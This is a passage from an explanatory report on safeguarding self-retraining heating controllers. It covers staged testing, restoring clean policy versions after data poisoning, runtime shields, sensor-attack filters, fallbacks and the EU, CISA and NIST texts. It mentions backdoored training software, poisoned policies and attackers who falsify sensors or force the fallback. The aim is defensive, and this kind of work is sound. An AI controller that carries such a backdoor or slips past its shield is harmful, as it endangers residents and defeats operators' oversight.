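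If the policy passes these checks, the operator releases it in two of the 40 flats for two weeks and measures the temperature there with a separate, calibrated thermometer. This can reveal problems that the simulation left out, such as a sticking radiator valve. A trial in mild weather can't show how the policy behaves in a hard frost, so the building still needs protection after the full release.

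The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends a similar sequence in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. The guidance advises operators to begin on infrastructure built for testing, continue on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then move to production.

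### When the earlier version is also bad

If the tests miss a bad update, the operator can undo it by restoring an earlier policy. For example, an update might pass every check in January, and residents might complain in March, after the controller has retrained again in February. CISA recommends maintaining a "known good state" so that operators know when to restore a system from a backup.

The most recent backup may also be corrupted. The version from the end of January had already learned from the faulty thermometers, so going back one month would hardly help. The operator needs the December version, and can tell only from the provenance record that the new thermometers arrived after it was saved. An operator who keeps only the last two versions no longer has a clean one.

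If the bad readings remain in the archive after the December policy is restored, the controller will learn from them again at the end of March, so someone has to delete or correct them before then. If the fault lies in the training software, as with the altered rollout buffer in TrojanentRL, every policy version trained since that software was installed may contain the backdoor. If an attacker poisoned the first version, the operator has no clean version to restore and must train a new policy with verified data and software.

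### Hard limits and runtime shields

The simplest hard limit is a fixed range for each command, such as thermostat setpoints between 17 and 23 °C. It stops extreme commands, whether they come from a sensor fault, a poisoned update or a backdoor.

A runtime shield also considers the current state. It checks each action just before the equipment carries it out and replaces any that would violate a stated safety condition. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that works outside the learning rule, so a designer can combine it with any learning algorithm.

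Suppose the room must never fall below 16 °C. With the heater off, it loses at most 2 °C in an hour, and with the heater on, it at least keeps its temperature. The shield then allows "off" only if

T − 2 ≥ 16

which means at 18 °C or above. If the policy chooses "off" at 17 °C, the shield turns the heater on.

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the shield can use probabilities. One rule that Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use allows action a in state s if

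Σ P(s′ | s, a) ≥ p

where the sum runs over all next states s′ in a safe set and p is the required probability. If an open window makes the room lose more than 2 °C in 3% of hours, the shield allows "off" at 18 °C for p = 0.95 but blocks it for p = 0.99. The safe set must contain only states from which the controller can stay safe. If the heater takes an hour to warm up, a room at 16.1 °C is still above the limit but doesn't belong in the set.

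For a heater with adjustable power, a safety filter can make a smaller correction. It chooses the power closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − κ) h(now)

Here h is the margin above the limit, T − 16, and κ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the room may lose in one step. Suppose κ is 0.5 and each kilowatt raises the next temperature by 2 °C. At 18 °C, the margin is 2, so the next temperature must be at least 17 °C. If the policy chooses 0.2 kilowatts, which would let the room cool to 16.4 °C, the filter raises the power to 0.5 kilowatts.

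A shield enforces only the condition its designer wrote down. If a poisoned policy always chose "off", the room would cool to 16 °C and the shield would keep it there all winter. The shield would also allow a poisoned policy to hold the room at 25 °C, although that takes about 25% more heat than holding it at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. An upper limit of 23 °C would reduce the waste but not end it.

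The shield can also corrupt later training. If the policy chooses "off" at 17 °C and the shield turns the heater on, the log has to record "on". Otherwise the policy learns that the room stays warm without heating, and chooses "off" more often.

### Limits in a real house and in simulation

In the occupied house in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues used a rule outside the learning algorithm to block every setpoint below 17 °C, whatever the controller had learned. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise, an average of 19.5 °C.

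The house averaged 18.3 °C under the learning controller, compared with 19.9 °C under constant setpoints. A standard formula predicted that about 14% of people would be dissatisfied with the learning controller's temperatures, above the 10% that practitioners usually accept. The first of three complaints came on the second day, when the house had cooled. The other two came in mid-February, when both the setpoint and the room were at 18 °C. A minimum setpoint of 17 °C could not have prevented these complaints, because it allowed setpoints up to 3 °C below what the occupants wanted during the day.

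The same lower limit applied to the conventional predictive controller the researchers tested in the house, and they didn't run the learning controller without it. The experiment therefore shows that a lower limit can work alongside a controller that learns every night, but not how much harm the limit prevented.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without a shield in a small simulated world, where they have to reach a goal along a slippery cliff beside lava. The shield calculated the risk of every action in every state. Agents with a shield slipped into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The agent without one kept falling in throughout training but eventually earned a reasonable reward, so a test based on reward alone could have approved it. The shield had a complete model of this world, which is rarely available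 for a real building.

A designer can try to prove in advance that a policy is safe, instead of correcting its actions during operation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* does this for a policy that controls eight zones, which should stay between 20 and 26 °C. The method uses recorded transitions to calculate how much the next temperature could differ in a similar but unrecorded state. Once all the zones are inside the band, they should never leave it if this difference, r, is less than 3 °C (half the band's width) and every recorded next temperature is inside the band and at least r from its limits.

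The researchers certified their policy with a margin of 2.003 °C, so r was about 1 °C. In the simulated year, however, at least one zone was outside the band 15.4% of the time, or about 56 days. Unless all of that time came before the zones first entered the band, the certificate can't have covered every situation in that year. One possible reason is that the method estimates the building's sensitivity from recorded data. If the building can react more strongly than it did in those records, r would be too small.

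The policy still clearly improved on a rule-based controller, which left the band 46.6% of the time, but the policy saved only 2.4% of the energy. A second learning controller, which the researchers did not certify, saved 27.6% and left the band 37.8% of the time.

### A shield with a false sensor

If the thermometer in the heating example reads 3 °C too high, it shows 18 °C when the room is at 15 °C, and the shield allows "off". The room can then fall to 13 °C without the reading dropping below the 16 °C limit. A shield that shares its sensor with the policy gives little protection against false readings because the same error affects both.

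The designer can allow for an error e by requiring

reading − e − 2 ≥ 16

With e = 0.5, the shield allows the heater to be off at readings of 18.5 °C or higher. To cover an error of 3 °C, it would have to keep the heater on at every reading below 21 °C, which wastes energy whenever the thermometer is correct.

Scarbro and Mangal use measured error rates instead of a fixed allowance. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe with a required probability under every estimate of the true state that fits the data. One of their numerical examples can be applied to a room that is either warm, in which case "off" is safe, or cold. Before the next reading, the probability that the room is warm lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor reports "warm" in 70 to 90% of warm rooms and 20 to 40% of cold ones. If it now reports "warm", the lowest possible probability that the room really is warm is

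0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

The shield therefore allows "off" if the required probability is 0.5 but blocks it if the requirement is 0.6.

In four simulated tasks, including an aircraft that taxis by camera, this approach and its variants were safer than earlier methods. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models. The guarantee also applies only while the error rates stay within the measured ranges, so it doesn't cover an attacker who makes the sensor report "warm" every time.

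Extra sensors can protect against such an attacker. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, developed a filter for drones that is designed to work when any of the sensors could be false, as long as the number of false ones stays within a set limit. It leaves out each possible group of false sensors in turn, checks whether the remaining measurements are consistent with one another and with the drone's recent commands, and collects all the states the drone could be in. It then chooses the command closest to the original that is safe in all those states.

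Suppose two thermometers read 19 and 16 °C, each is accurate to within 0.5 °C when it works, and at most one reading is false. The room could be as cold as 15.5 °C, so the shield turns the heater on. If the lower reading is false, this wastes some energy but keeps the room safe. A third thermometer would help identify the false reading, unless an attacker controls two of the three.

Tan and colleagues report that the filter kept drones safe under sensor attacks in simulations and real flights. The drones followed ordinary flight commands rather than a learned policy, but the filter treats both the same way. It guarantees safety only if a safe command always exists, which is hard to check in advance. Under some attacks, no single command is safe in every state the drone could be in.

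### When the fallback takes over

A shield needs a fallback for states in which it can't approve any action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) shows that shields can lead an agent into these "stuck" states even when the agent knows the true state. For example, suppose a heat pump must stay off for an hour after it stops, and it has just stopped in a room at 17 °C. Restarting it would break the rule that protects the pump, but leaving it off would break the temperature limit.

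A fallback controller is a simple controller that replaces the policy in these cases, or when readings are missing or the policy's results fall below a set standard. Tan and colleagues had their drone stop moving when the filter found no safe command. For a heated room, the fallback could be a mechanical thermostat that turns on an electric heater below 17 °C. The fallback should have its own temperature sensor and work without the network, so that the fault that disabled the policy doesn't disable it too.

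An attacker can also trigger the fallback, for example by sending impossible readings. The building then loses the policy's energy savings but stays warm, which is usually better than letting the attacker choose the actions. The building also loses these savings if a statistical alarm often triggers the fallback by mistake.

CISA recommends having mechanisms to return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and setting thresholds for when to use them. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. Staff therefore need regular practice for manual control to work as a fallback.

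### What the official texts require

Of three prominent official texts on this subject, only Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, and it doesn't apply yet.

| | NIST taxonomy | CISA guidance | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | No | Yes |
| For whom | Anyone who develops or assesses machine-learning systems | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
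| Date | Published in 2025 | Published on 3 December 2025 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Role | Classifies attacks | Recommends safeguards | Requires "appropriate" robustness and security |

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary. It doesn't set operating limits for a controller.

The CISA guidance covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. Besides testing and fallback, it recommends that operators log the inputs and outputs of AI components, check results against other sensors, and keep a person involved in critical decisions. It urges caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can grow before anyone notices.

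CISA also advises operators to keep refining their models with new data while watching for data poisoning. These recommendations can conflict because each new batch of training data gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. An operator who follows both needs checks like those in the 40 flats between the new data and the next policy.

Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article uses "model poisoning" for attacks on pre-trained components used in training, whereas NIST uses the term for tampering with a model's parameters. Editing a trained policy is therefore model poisoning under NIST's definition, but Article 15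 probably covers it under the general ban on exploitable weaknesses that let outsiders alter a system's behaviour.

The article has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A heating controller is in such a loop if it never heats at 20 °C and so never collects the data that would correct its mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of shifts in a system's data, so they can do harm without an attacker.

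Whether a controller counts as high-risk depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists safety components used in road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as the law on lifts. A learned traffic-signal controller could be high-risk if it acts as a safety component, but a controller that only adjusts comfort in one home probably isn't.

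These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. The EU has since postponed both dates. An online edition of the Act now lists *Article 15* as applying from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

### No agreed limit on drift

Neither CISA nor Article 15 gives a number for how much a policy may change before someone must review it, what share of false readings a controller must withstand, or how many earlier versions an operator must keep. CISA's fictional business case for an AI system that predicts generator failures sets targets such as 25% less downtime, but no limit on drift. CISA uses "model drift" to mean a loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data. That wouldn't necessarily cover a controller that fits its new data well because it has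 learned from a faulty thermometer.

Under Article 15, providers must state in the instructions for use their system's accuracy and how they measured it, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly address office and business computing, not physical equipment.

Until suitable standards exist, operators have to set their own limits. One way is to retrain the same controller 20 times on verified data, measure how much each new policy differs from the old one, and have a person review any later update that changes the policy more than all 20 did. Roughly one clean update in 20 would exceed this limit by chance, which means about one unnecessary review every 20 months if the controller retrains monthly, or every three weeks if it retrains nightly. Since a small change in the policy can still be harmful,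 the operator also needs a limit on the result, such as no more than two hours a month below 18 °C, measured by a thermometer that the controller doesn't use.
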